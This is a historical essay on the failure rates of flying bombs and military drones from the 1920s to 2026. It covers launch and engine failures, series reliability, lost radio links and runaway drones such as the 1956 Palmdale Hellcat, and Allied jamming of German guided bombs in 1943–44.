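By the late 1920s, flying bombs could fly some distance. Of the first seven Larynx flying bombs, launched between July 1927 and May 1929, only one crashed soon after leaving the catapult. The other six flew at least as far as planned, assuming the RAF was right about how far the one it lost in September 1927 had flown. Two launched in 1928 flew about 50 miles each and came down 1.6 and 4.5 miles from their targets.

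The RAF then moved the trials to a 200-mile desert course in Iraq, where all five launches failed. Three of the missiles flew 27, 60 and 32 miles. Another crashed on the launching platform, and observers last saw the fifth at the 22-mile mark. The airmen blamed vapour lock, in which fuel boils in the pipe and bubbles reach the engine instead of liquid. If they were right, the heat made the difference, because the same type of missile had flown 112 miles from the Bristol Channel in October 1927. Engineers could presumably have fixed the fault once they knew of it, but it had not appeared in two years of trials in a cooler climate, and when it did appear, there was no pilot aboard to try to keep the engine running.

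The American A-1 of 1941 was a monoplane with a 200-horsepower engine, designed to carry a 500-pound bomb for 400 miles. Charles Kettering, by then head of research at General Motors, had proposed it. The Army tested it 12 times in California and Florida. The first crashed as soon as it left its launching track. Three more were lost on takeoff or while taxiing, and three flew for ten minutes or less. The remaining five stayed up for more than an hour, so the engine and airframe were evidently sound enough. But even on the long flights, the testers complained of poor directional control, and after the first four they judged both the preset and the radio controls unsatisfactory. They added a catapult, altitude control and later landing gear, but made the same complaint after the last two flights, in May 1943. The Army cancelled the A-1 that autumn after spending about $350,000.

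### Engines that needed a running start

The V-1's engine was a pulsejet, a tube with shutters at the front that opened to let in air and closed as the fuel burned, about 50 times a second. It was cheap, but it could not operate below 150 mph, so a catapult had to bring the missile to about 200 mph on a ramp. To reach that speed within 170 feet, the V-1 had to accelerate at nearly eight times the force of gravity on average.

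On the first night of the V-1 offensive, 12 to 13 June 1944, many crews were using their ramps and catapults for the first time, without safety equipment. None of the first nine missiles reached Britain. Of the next ten, five crashed soon after launch, one disappeared and four arrived. Practice helped, but Werrell writes that about one V-1 in five was faulty. Some blew up on the ramp, some came down soon after launch, and others strayed far from their course. Crashes soon after launch alone accounted for about 2,000 of the 10,492 V-1s that Germany launched against Britain, or 19 percent.

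Lengthening the ramp clearly helped. Accidents happened in 9 percent of launches from the early 138-foot ramp and in 2 percent from a later 170-foot one. Werrell does not explain the difference, but two possible reasons can be inferred from the ramp lengths. At the same launch speed, the longer ramp reduces the average acceleration from almost ten times gravity to eight, which puts less stress on the gyroscope and everything else aboard. With the same push, a missile that leaves the long ramp at 200 mph would have left the short one at only 180, closer to the speed at which the engine stops working. Ramp accidents explain less than half of the early crashes, so most of the missiles that came down near the launch sites must have left the ramp intact.

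Werrell thinks that accidents at the launch sites probably killed more Germans than Allied bombs did there, and the bombs killed 185. Air launching avoided the ramp but was also dangerous. Germany lost 77 of the bombers that carried V-1s, only 16 of them to Allied fighters.

German tests between August and November 1944 give a better idea of the weapon's accuracy than the combat reports, some of which British intelligence was falsifying. A shot counted as a success if it landed within 30 kilometres of the aim point at a range of 225 kilometres, or within 15 kilometres at a range of 100. Of 258 missiles, 81 (31.4 percent) met this standard. The Germans attributed at least 35 percent of the failures, or about 62 missiles, to premature crashes. Leaving those out raises the success rate only to 41 percent. Better engines and launchers would have helped, but more of the failures came from missiles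 that flew properly and landed too far from the aim point.

The fuel problem of 1918 also reappeared in the V-1. When the V-1 dived towards its target, the nose-down angle usually cut off the fuel and stopped the engine, and people below learned to take the silence as a warning.

The Navaho, a supersonic American missile of the 1950s, had ramjets that relied on forward speed to compress air, so they could not start until a 76-foot rocket booster had brought the missile up to speed. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the first missile in April 1956, though it was due in January 1954. The first flight lasted 26 seconds, and ten launch attempts then failed before a second Navaho left the ground. People on the program called it "Never go, Navaho". Werrell lists 11 launches.

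| Date | How the flight ended |
|---|---|
| 6 Nov 1956 | Failed after 26 seconds |
| 22 Mar 1957 | Came down 25 miles away, after less than five minutes |
| 25 Apr 1957 | Fell back on the launch pad and exploded |
| 26 Jun 1957 | Ramjets failed |
| 12 Aug 1957 | Ramjets failed after 230 miles |
| 18 Sept 1957 | Ended a third of the way through a 1,500-mile flight |
| 13 Nov 1957 | Crashed 90 miles away |
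| 10 Jan 1958 | Engine went out after the missile had turned around |
| 25 Feb 1958 | Booster shut down after 20 seconds |
| 11 Sept 1958 | Ramjets did not start |
| 18 Nov 1958 | Broke up at 77,000 feet |

Engine or booster failure ended at least five of these Navaho flights. The Air Force cancelled the program in July 1957, after the fourth flight, and flew the remaining missiles to recover some knowledge from it. The program cost more than $700 million and produced less than an hour and a half of total flight time.

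### Reliability of parts in series

Engineers describe parts as being in series when the whole machine fails if any one of them fails. A flying bomb's catapult, engine, fuel supply, gyroscope, control motors and distance gear are all in series. If the failures are independent, the chance that the weapon works is the product of the chances that each part works:

R = r₁ × r₂ × ... × rₙ

If a weapon depends on ten parts that each work 95 percent of the time, its reliability is R = 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About four in ten such weapons would fail, even though any single part would work in 19 out of 20 tests. With 20 such parts, R falls to about 0.36. For a ten-part weapon to be 95 percent reliable, each part has to work about 99.5 percent of the time.

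If a fifth of V-1s failed and each depended on ten equally reliable parts, each part would have worked almost 98 percent of the time, which is respectable for a cheap wartime product. The Matador, a Cold War cruise missile that the Air Force rated at 71 percent over 74 launches, would have needed parts that worked about 97 percent of the time. For the Navy-Sperry bomb, a success rate of 1 in 12 implies only 78 percent per part. But much the same controls had flown more than 100 times in the N-9, so it is more likely that most of the bomb's parts were tolerable and a few, above all the launching gear and the airframe, were very bad.

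The formula assumes that parts fail independently, but one hard launch can damage the gyroscope, the wiring and the engine together. It also treats failures as random, but an unstable airframe will tend to crash on every flight until somebody redesigns it.

Designers can reduce the combined risk of failure by carrying spares. If two parts each work 95 percent of the time and either can do the job, both fail on only one flight in 400, and a weapon with ten such pairs would work more than 97 percent of the time. Spares add weight and cost. Merlin notes that remotely piloted research aircraft were cheaper partly because designers left out the backup systems they usually added for the crew's safety. The pilot is also a kind of backup. If he could rescue the aircraft from half of all part failures, the ten-part machine without spares would work 78 percent of the time instead of 60.

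### Why the wrecks taught so little

Aircraft designers in 1918 worked largely by trial and error, so they needed to know why a test had failed. A pilot could often tell them, but flying bombs carried no pilot, and engineers could seldom determine the cause from the wreckage. The Bug, covered in muslin and brown wrapping paper, was too fragile to survive most crashes. Each crash used up part of a small stock, so the engineers had few chances to change one thing and try again.

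The problem is worse when parts must work in sequence, because the first fault hides any later ones. When a bomb crashes off the catapult, its distance gear goes untested. As far as the record shows, the Navy's gear had perhaps two real trials in flight, the 1,000-yard success of March 1918 and the N-9 flight in October, when it malfunctioned.

The Larynxes of 1927 carried a radio transmitter that let ground stations follow their direction and engine speed, so some information about a flight was available even if the missile crashed. Werrell calls this perhaps the first use of telemetry, the sending of measurements by radio from an aircraft. An engine-speed signal helps engineers tell whether a missile lost power or went off course.

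Another approach was to build a test vehicle that could land. North American did this before the Navaho with the X-10, which had turbojets, radio control and landing gear. One X-10 flew eight times between October 1953 and March 1955, surviving a wheels-up landing on the fifth flight with only minor damage. The Navaho still failed. Werrell writes that its difficulties affected just about everything except the airframe. The X-10 had tested a similar airframe in flight, but it had no ramjets and so could not test the Navaho's.

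The third way was to launch a great many. American engineers copied the V-1 from salvaged parts as the JB-2, and by 3 December 1944 they had 2 successes in 10 attempts. By June 1945 the total was 128 in 164, so about 82 percent of the launches in between succeeded. The JB-2 was still a cheap, one-way machine, at $8,620 each, but the engineers had a proven design to copy and launched more than 150 in six months, four times as many as both American services had launched in the 36 tests of 1917 to 1919. Northrop's JB-10 used the same type of engine in a much more elegant airframe and cost $55,425 each, but only 2 of its 10 flights were even partly successful. Its main problem was instability in pitch, which Sperry's team had also encountered in 1918.

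### Engine and control failures in present-day drones

The large drones that the United States flies today take off from runways, so they need no catapult, and they normally return, so they can be inspected. Even so, when the US Department of Defense studied drone reliability in the early 2000s, the main causes of crashes were the same as before. Norris reported in Flight International that most crashes involved propulsion, with flight control second. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official, blamed cost-cutting: "In the drive to make it less expensive, we have cut corners". The Congressional Research Service (2003) put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at 100 times that of manned ones.

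The share of mishaps due to people is less certain. Adams (2005) reports that the Pentagon's 2003 study attributed 17 percent to human error, while other studies gave 34 to 51 percent. An Air Force study of 221 accidents between 1994 and 2003 found human factors in 133 of them, or 60 percent. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an accident can involve a human factor without being caused by human error. A badly maintained engine could also count as both a mechanical failure and a human factor.

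Accident rates then fell a great deal. The Air Force calls its most serious accidents "Class A mishaps", now defined as those that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, Air Force drones had 13 in what was apparently fiscal 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. That was below the rate for the F-16, a piloted fighter, and an Air Force safety engineer credited redesign. At that rate, a drone on a 20-hour flight had about one chance in 1,300 of a serious accident, whereas about one V-1 in five crashed within minutes.

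Even a low accident rate produces many crashes if the aircraft fly enough. A Washington Post investigation, summarized in AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001*, found that more than 400 large American military drones had been lost or damaged in major accidents. The causes included mechanical breakdown, human error and bad weather. The reporters used more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records, more evidence than Sperry and Kettering ever had.

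More recent figures are incomplete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) reports that the MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone, averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, and that accidents destroyed nearly five aircraft a year. The Air Force had not updated its public MQ-9 figures since then, but it had logged three Class A mishaps for all its unmanned aircraft in 2025 by 5 August. These are counts, so they do not show whether the rate per flight hour is still falling. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the severe accident rate rose 55 percent in four years, but that rate covers all military aircraft, including manned ones, so it does not show the trend for drones.

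The figures for reusable drones are also of little use for judging cheap attack drones built for a single flight. These share the Bug's disadvantage that the maker rarely gets one back after a real mission. Telemetry and large production runs should make up for much of this, as they did for the JB-2, but only if somebody records and studies the failures.

The cause of a crash can remain uncertain even when the drone is expensive and reusable. In December 2024 (the date given by Task & Purpose), an MQ-9 over the Mediterranean lost all thrust when its propeller came loose from the engine. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that the manufacturer suspected a retaining ring, a small part with a history of excessive wear. The ring was about halfway through its 3,000-hour service life. The investigator could not definitively establish the cause because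 the wreckage was at the bottom of the sea.

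## Loss of the radio link and runaway drones

In August 2025 a damaged wire shut down the fuel system of a $23 million MQ-9 Reaper over the Middle East, and the engine stopped. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew in South Dakota tried twice to restart the engine and glided the drone for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing. They lost the aircraft even though the radio link kept working and they steered it until it reached the ground.

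A runaway drone has roughly the opposite problem. Its engine runs and its autopilot keeps it level, but nobody can decide where it goes.

### How a command reaches the drone

The QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter) was a small unmanned helicopter that carried homing torpedoes from US Navy destroyers in the 1960s. Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The DASH WEAPON SYSTEM*, a history from the manufacturer's heritage group, traces a command through it step by step:

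1. The controller on deck moves a stick for direction or turns a knob for heading or height, and his control set produces a digital signal.
2. A relay assembly passes the signal to a coder, which turns it into audio tones.
3. A UHF radio transmitter sends the tones to the drone.
4. The drone's receiver strips away the carrier wave, and a decoder recovers the command.
5. The decoder puts out a voltage for steering, or closes a switch to arm or release a torpedo.
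6. An amplifier combines the steering voltage with signals from the gyroscopes and the height sensor, then drives the clutches that tilt the rotors or change their pitch.

None of these parts had a backup, on the ship or in the drone, so a single failure could cost the Navy the aircraft.

The chain can also break while every part works. UHF radio travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth cuts off a drone that is low and far away. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly

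d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

*Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, a reference page on the drone, gives a combat radius of about 56 kilometres. If the destroyer's antenna stood 25 metres above the sea, the drone had to stay above about 75 metres to receive commands at that range.

Drones that fly beyond line of sight need a relay, now usually a satellite. A Reaper still uses a line-of-sight radio near the runway, where a local crew takes over for takeoff and landing. The link can also be lost during this handover. Before one Reaper landing, the pilot switched off the modem that connected the drone to its distant mission crew. During the final approach, another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the local downlink. According to the U.S. Air Force, the landing drone hit terrain and nobody recovered any wreckage.

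### A lost signal and a drone that cannot respond

An operator cannot easily tell a lost signal from a broken control motor, because in both cases he moves the stick and nothing happens. The drone's receiver can detect that the signal has stopped, and a timer or computer can then start a program for that situation. But the program will not start if the decoder or a motor fails while the signal is still arriving.

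The Aphrodite bomber that came down in Sweden evidently had this kind of fault, since it still obeyed commands to turn. More recently, a Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, stopped responding to its pilot shortly after takeoff from Kandahar in Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that its sensors also switched off unexpectedly, which suggests a fault on board. It crashed in an unpopulated area south of the base.

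A radio link can also fail in only one direction. On 8 March 2016 a Predator stopped sending data back to its crew but kept receiving and carrying out their commands. The crew had no clear sign that the command link still worked. Their throttle was at idle, and the autopilot was set to hold airspeed. Without power, an aircraft can hold its speed only by losing height, so the Predator descended into the ground. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the missing indication, unclear emergency checklists and the confusion caused by an instructor's unscheduled presence.

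### What a drone can do without commands

A designer has to decide in advance what the drone should do when commands stop. Each choice carries its own danger.

| Behaviour | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and height | An autopilot | The drone flies until its fuel runs out and comes down far away |
| Circle | An autopilot, preferably a safe place to circle | It crashes nearby if the link never returns |
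| Return to a set point | A way to fix its position, and a correct route | A bad route leads into hills or other aircraft, and a good one leads back towards its own side |
| Climb away from the runway | Automatic control of throttle and pitch | The automatic settings may clash with the pilot's when the link returns |
| Cut the engine | A switch and a timer | The drone falls on whatever is below, perhaps after a harmless interruption |
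| Destroy itself | An explosive charge and a trigger | Debris falls, and the charge may go off when it should not |

The drones of the 1940s could not find their way home. The Swedish runaway got away by holding its course, but the drone that circled Ipswich shows that one that stays nearby is not much safer.

The designer must also choose how long the drone waits before treating the link as lost. Radio links often drop out briefly, so a drone that reacts at once will abandon good flights. But at 200 mph, a drone that waits 30 seconds will fly 2.7 kilometres without commands. No single delay suits both a high cruise over the sea and the last few metres above a runway, so using one rule for the whole flight is a poor idea.

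### The Battle of Palmdale

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a radio-controlled F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles, as a target for a missile test. The Hellcat was a propeller-driven fighter from the Second World War, and this one was painted bright red. *The Battle of Palmdale* gives the fullest account of the flight. It is by the X-Hunters, a team of wreck-hunters whose co-founder, Peter Merlin, also wrote NASA's *Crash Course*.

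The drone took off at 11:34 and climbed out over the Pacific. When the controllers tried to steer it to the target area, it did not respond. Instead, it made a climbing turn to the south-east, towards Los Angeles.

Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* said that either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft may have failed. Neither fault explains why the Hellcat kept turning for most of its flight. Its rudder or autopilot may have been slightly off centre, but this is a guess.

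The Navy asked the Air Force for help, and two F-89D Scorpion jets took off from Oxnard, five miles from Point Mugu. Each carried 104 unguided "Mighty Mouse" rockets, 52 in a pod on each wingtip, and no cannon. The rockets were meant to be fired in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers. The Hughes E-6 fire-control system, a radar and computer, fired them automatically.

The Scorpions caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet, north-east of Los Angeles. It crossed the city and circled over Santa Paula while the crews waited for it to reach open country. The fire-control system had one mode for attacking from level flight and another for attacking in a turn. The crews chose the turning mode because the drone was turning almost continuously, but the rockets repeatedly failed to fire. The X-Hunters attribute this to a design fault discovered only later.

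When the drone headed back towards Los Angeles, the crews gave up on the automatic system and fired manually. The Air Force had removed the jets' gun sights a month earlier, on the assumption that the automatic system made them unnecessary, so the crews had to aim unguided rockets by eye at a single small aircraft.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, which draws on Merlin's research and newspapers of the time, gives the salvos for each jet.

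| Firing | Area where rockets fell | Rockets per jet | Both jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near Castaic | 42 | 84 |
| Second | Near Newhall | 32 | 64 |
| Third | Palmdale | 30 | 60 |
| Total | | 104 | 208 |

The total matches the jets' full load and the newspaper headline, "208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane". Counting the second and third salvos as totals for both jets, rather than for each jet, gives a figure 62 rockets too low.

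None of the rockets brought the drone down. According to War History Online's *The Battle of Palmdale Where the U.S. Military was Embarrassed* and the columnist Brantingham, several rockets from the first salvo glanced off the fuselage without exploding. The X-Hunters record no hits, only a salvo that passed just below the drone.

A Los Angeles newspaper reported that the rockets should have armed themselves after launch and disarmed themselves as they slowed down after a miss. Many plainly did not disarm. Searchers found 15 unexploded rockets, including two buried up to their fins that a sheriff's captain spotted from a helicopter. War History Online says up to 193 exploded, which seems to be the total fired minus those 15. The true number may be lower, because this count would include any unexploded rockets that nobody found in the brush.

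The rockets started a fire that burned 150 acres north of Castaic and another that burned 100 acres in Placerita Canyon, where several oil sumps caught fire. The Placerita fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. The largest fire burned 350 acres in Soledad Canyon. Five hundred firefighters took two days to bring the fires under control. Popular accounts give a total of 1,000 acres, but these three fires add up to only 600. The small fires around Palmdale would have had to burn the other 400, more than the Soledad Canyon fire did.

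In Palmdale, Edna Carlson was at home with her six-year-old son when a fragment came through the front window, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and stopped in a kitchen cupboard. A rocket exploded in the road in front of 17-year-old Larry Kempton's car, shredding a tyre and putting 17 holes in the radiator, hood and windshield. Brantingham adds that a rocket destroyed two workmen's truck just after they had left it to sit under a tree. Nobody was hurt.

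The Hellcat passed over the town, ran out of fuel and spiralled down into the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport, cutting three power lines as it fell. Those lines are the only damage attributed to the drone itself; the rockets fired at it caused the rest. The decision to shoot was reasonable, since nobody could know that the drone would miss Los Angeles, but the choice of weapon was a mistake. It was built to scatter rockets across a bomber formation, and it was used over a county full of dry brush and houses.

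### The QH-50 DASH

Palmdale was a single flight. DASH lost aircraft by the hundred. The Navy stated that it had lost 411 of 746 by 1 June 1970, or 55 percent. (*Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* counts 373 of the C model and 370 of the D, three fewer in all.)

The Navy was refitting its old destroyers for the drone ahead of schedule, so it rushed the testing. The first drones went to sea with unsolved problems in their automatic stabilization, and 27 crashed in the first two months of operations. In June 1963 the Navy grounded the initial batch of 80 because vibration under full load disturbed the barometric height control. The Navy had put the drone into production before finishing its development, according to a review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970).

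The usual breakdown of causes comes from the Gyrodyne foundation, which credits it to GAO. It attributes 80 percent of losses to electronic failures on the ship or in the drone, 10 percent to controller error, 5 percent to enemy action over Vietnam and 5 percent to the airframe or engine. The foundation also describes the complex control system as government-furnished, so the breakdown favors the company that built the helicopter. It is still plausible. Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026), an essay on a naval history blog, also attributes 80 percent of losses to electronics, and adds that the drone was sensitive to electromagnetic interference and that ships had too few people to maintain it.

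DASH had no return link, which caused much of the trouble. The controller sent a command and watched the ship's radar to see whether the drone changed course. The drone was a poor radar target and carried no transponder (a radio that answers radar signals), so he could easily lose track of it. He also could not tell which way it was pointing. When the Navy put television cameras on some drones to observe gunfire off Vietnam, the pictures showed that the drones were responding to commands even though the controllers did not know where they were. An unknown share of the "runaways" may therefore have still been responding to commands after their controllers lost track of them.

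The observation drones also carried telemetry and a transponder, and Naval Gazing judges them reasonably successful. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH* reproduces a 1970 letter by Navy officer Ira Anderson, who put much of the blame on the Navy. Trainees learned emergency procedures in lectures because there was no simulator, and they left the program for good after about two years as controllers.

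Japan's experience supports him up to a point. Its navy had 20 of the drones, including loans, and reportedly lost three. The foundation gives an average of 500 flight hours per loss for the Japanese drones in early 1970, compared with 80 for the US Navy's in 1968. If the risk is constant, the share of drones that survive *t* flight hours each is e^(−t/T), where T is the average number of hours per loss. Half the American drones would be lost after about 55 hours each, and half the Japanese ones after about 350. The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese fleet was small and made short deployments, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by the helicopter's design.

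### The Fire Scout near Washington

The return program on a US Navy drone failed in 2010, although War History Online writes that another Palmdale would be "nearly impossible" today because modern drones will either return to base or destroy themselves.

On 2 August 2010, operators lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should then have flown straight back to the airfield and landed, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) said it flew 23 miles, and FlightGlobal gives the equivalent 20 nautical miles. NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted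 Air Space* reports that the aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city, so The Register's headline is exaggerated.

The operators regained control of the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station, so the drone's receiver must still have been working. The Navy found a software fault that let the aircraft depart from its program, and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register reports that a user's action also contributed.

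A return program is hard to test because it runs only when something else has gone wrong, and that can happen in more combinations of circumstances than a test team is likely to try. The outcome was still far better than in 1956, as the operators had a second station available and nobody had to fire at the drone.

### When the link comes back

The best-documented recent case began with a 15-second interruption as a Reaper was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. Air Combat Command announced the release of the findings two years later in *MQ-9A ABBREVIATED ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence of events to the second.

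| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | The drone touches down, and the pilot moves his throttle to idle |
| 02:02:14 | The command link fails, and the drone automatically applies full power to go around |
| 02:02:23 | It lifts off |
| 02:02:29 | The link returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the pilot's lever |
| 02:02:33 | The drone stalls and begins to fall |
| 02:02:40 | The pilot applies full throttle and pitches the nose up steeply, which deepens the stall |
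| 02:02:44 | The drone hits the runway |

The lost-link program worked as intended, getting the drone off the ground and away from people. The aircraft was climbing when the link came back, but an idle command that had been correct 18 seconds earlier then destroyed it.

Reaper crews knew of this hazard. If they lose the link, they should either move the throttle to match the automatic setting or switch off the ground transmitter so that the link cannot return at a bad moment. This crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning, and their camera picture changed from daylight television to infrared. They saw that the drone was going around but did not realize that its lost-link program was flying it. They were also unlucky. The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took over by hand because the drone was too high, and the returning link gives control straight back to the pilot's levers only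 after a manual landing attempt.

The board named two causes, the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure, and listed poor data-link conditions as a contributing factor. The crew already knew of link problems with this drone, and technicians had replaced a ground antenna twice. The board was right about the crew's error, but the drone's design made that error easy to make. A drone that kept its automatic settings until the pilot actively took over would not have stalled, though a pilot who urgently needed control would get it a moment later.

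Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes a drone that drifted left during its takeoff run at Kanoya. The pilot was applying right rudder when the link failed, and the drone began an automatic takeoff. The crew were slow to block further commands. The link then returned just long enough to pass on the rudder command, and the drone veered towards the right edge of the runway. The drone's ground transmitter was in poor condition, and two others were operating on the same or a similar frequency.

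At Ali Al Salem in Kuwait on 24 September 2020, a Reaper was rolling out after landing when another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency. The first lost its uplink, turned left and, as programmed, tried to reach full power and take off again. It ran off the runway and suffered what Air Combat Command called catastrophic damage. In these cases, as in Aphrodite, the interference came from friendly crews sharing too few frequencies rather than from jamming.

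### Drones that stay lost

At cruising height, preprogrammed behaviour is an improvement on anything available in 1956, because the drone has a route to follow and its crew has hours to try to restore the link. Accident reports understate this benefit because they seldom cover drones that lose the link for ten minutes and then carry on. But the program works only as long as the aircraft does, and it doesn't show where the aircraft is.

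On 20 August 2011 a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, lost every data link over Afghanistan. Radar showed that it kept flying until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the controller followed the correct procedures and that investigators found no clear cause.

In September 2017 a new crew took over a Predator 16 hours into its mission and lost video and control within a minute of sitting down. The aircraft had been flying normally at 13,000 feet. Neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area could locate it with certainty where the link had failed or near its emergency route. The U.S. Air Force recorded its location as unknown.

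Large drones now also carry transponders that can send the code 7400 to warn air traffic controllers of a lost control link. On 9 April 2026 a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the Global Hawk, sent that code over the Persian Gulf, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026). It descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 in just under 15 minutes, reportedly switched to the general emergency code, 7700, and disappeared from tracking websites. The War Zone treated the 7400 signal as unconfirmed. The Navy listed the loss as a Class A mishap. Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* noted that it was unclear whether enemy fire or a mechanical fault had brought the drone down.

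## Jamming and deception

Worn parts, weak antennas and friendly crews sharing a frequency caused most of the lost radio links described so far. In the autumn of 1943, the Allied navies began trying to jam the links to two types of German bomb that needed radio control almost all the way to the target.

### Steering by a flare

The Hs 293 was a glider with a rocket booster and a 10-foot wingspan, meant for merchant ships and lightly built warships. The Fritz X, meant for battleships and cruisers, was a 3,100-pound armour-piercing bomb dropped from about 20,000 feet. Both used the same radio link, Kehl-Strassburg, named after its transmitter (Kehl) and receiver (Strassburg). A bombardier in the launching aircraft watched a flare burning in the bomb's tail and used a small joystick to keep it lined up with the ship.

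Price (1985) writes in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* that the link had 18 channels between 48 and 50 MHz, which let several aircraft attack together without steering one another's bombs. The US Navy magazine C.I.C. (1945) reports a captured set of crystals for 20 frequencies, spaced 100 kHz apart from 48.1 to 50.0 MHz. Naval Gazing's *The German Guided Bombs Part 1* (2019) gives the range as 48.2 to 49.9 MHz, which allows 18 channels at that spacing. The counts therefore probably differ only in whether they include 48.1 and 50.0 MHz.

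The bomb's control signal sounded like chirping to an Allied radio operator. Lutz (1944), in *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems*, a handbook for jamming crews, describes two tones, of 1,000 and 1,500 cycles per second, that alternated about ten times a second. The bomb turned left or right depending on which tone lasted longer. A second pair, at 8,000 and 12,000 cycles, controlled climb and descent. The tones did not identify the sender, so anyone who transmitted the right tone on the right channel could steer the bomb.

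Steering was difficult even without interference. The Hs 293's ailerons always moved to their full limit, so the bomb approached its target in wide curves. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the Fritz X allowed corrections of no more than 1,640 feet along its path, and it fell as an unguided bomb if the bombardier did not gain control within 15 seconds of release. The aircraft meanwhile had to fly straight and level.

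Paul Balke, a flight engineer whom Price interviewed, flew on a raid against shipping off Anzio, Italy, on 16 February 1944. His crew released their first Hs 293 about 7 kilometres from a ship and watched its flare for about 50 seconds until the bomb struck almost amidships. On the second run, tracer fire and smoke screens hid the flare, so the bombardier could no longer see the bomb to steer it, and it almost certainly fell into the sea.

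### Jammers on the wrong frequency

The first attack with the Hs 293, in the Bay of Biscay on 25 August 1943, did little damage. The National WWII Museum's *Hitler's Precision-Guided Bombs* reports hits on two British sloops, but the warheads failed to explode. Two days later the Germans sank the sloop Egret. (Price dates a sinking to the 25th, apparently combining the two attacks.) On 9 September, 12 bombers each dropped a Fritz X on the Italian fleet as it sailed to surrender. Two of the bombs hit the battleship Roma, which blew up, and one hit her sister ship.

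The Allies suspected radio control but did not know the frequency. Prisoners' statements suggested a frequency around 20 MHz, so the first improvised jammers transmitted there. C.I.C. says these jammers "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles". Many sailors bought electric razors after hearing a rumour that they would jam the bombs.

The US Naval Research Laboratory fitted two destroyer escorts, Frederick C. Davis and Herbert C. Jones, with jammers for 10 to 35 MHz. These could not jam the German link, but the ships also carried search receivers covering almost the whole radio spectrum. During an attack off Algeria on 6 November, the operators logged signals between 48 and 50 MHz just as lookouts saw bombs leaving the aircraft. The crews then rebuilt their jammers for that band. Nobody had tested the original sets. Carl Miller, one of the engineers, told Price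 that someone from the fleet took each one as soon as the laboratory finished it.

The rebuilt jammers were first used against a large attack on 26 November, when 21 bombers carrying two glide bombs each targeted a convoy off Algeria. Operators on the two ships detected about 20 control signals but could jam only a few channels at a time, and an Hs 293 sank the troopship Rohna, killing more than 1,100 people. During the attack, the operators on Jones delayed jamming long enough to record one signal, which gave the laboratory the tones it needed to design a better jammer.

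### Fifteen seconds to find a channel

A bomb was usually in the air for less than a minute, and the Navy trained its operators to find and jam a signal within 15 seconds. A scanning receiver showed every strong signal in the band as a spike on a screen. The operator picked out one he did not recognize, tuned a second receiver to it for a magnified view, and adjusted the jammer until its spike lay on top of the German one. Jamming would normally hide the German signal on the screen, so the equipment switched the jammer off for one sweep in every four. Lutz told crews to turn this feature off once they had matched the frequency, in case the bombardier steered the bomb during the gaps.

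The jamming operator then had a choice between blocking and false control. Blocking floods the receiver with a strong signal or noise, but once it stops, the bombardier can correct the course. False control imitates one of the steering tones, and a short burst can push the bomb so far off course that the bombardier has no time to bring it back.

The ships had an advantage in power. Lutz inferred from captured parts that the German transmitter produced less than 30 watts, while the new American jammers produced up to 1,000. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so at the bomb the ratio of jamming to control signal is

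J/S = (P_J / P_C) × (d_C / d_J)²

where P_J and P_C are the powers of the jammer and the control transmitter, and d_J and d_C are their distances from the bomb. Halfway between the two, the jammer is about 33 times stronger. When the bomb is one kilometre from the jamming ship and six from the aircraft, the ratio is about 1,200. The Germans had reduced this advantage by designing the bomb's antenna to favour signals from above, where the aircraft was, over signals from the surface.

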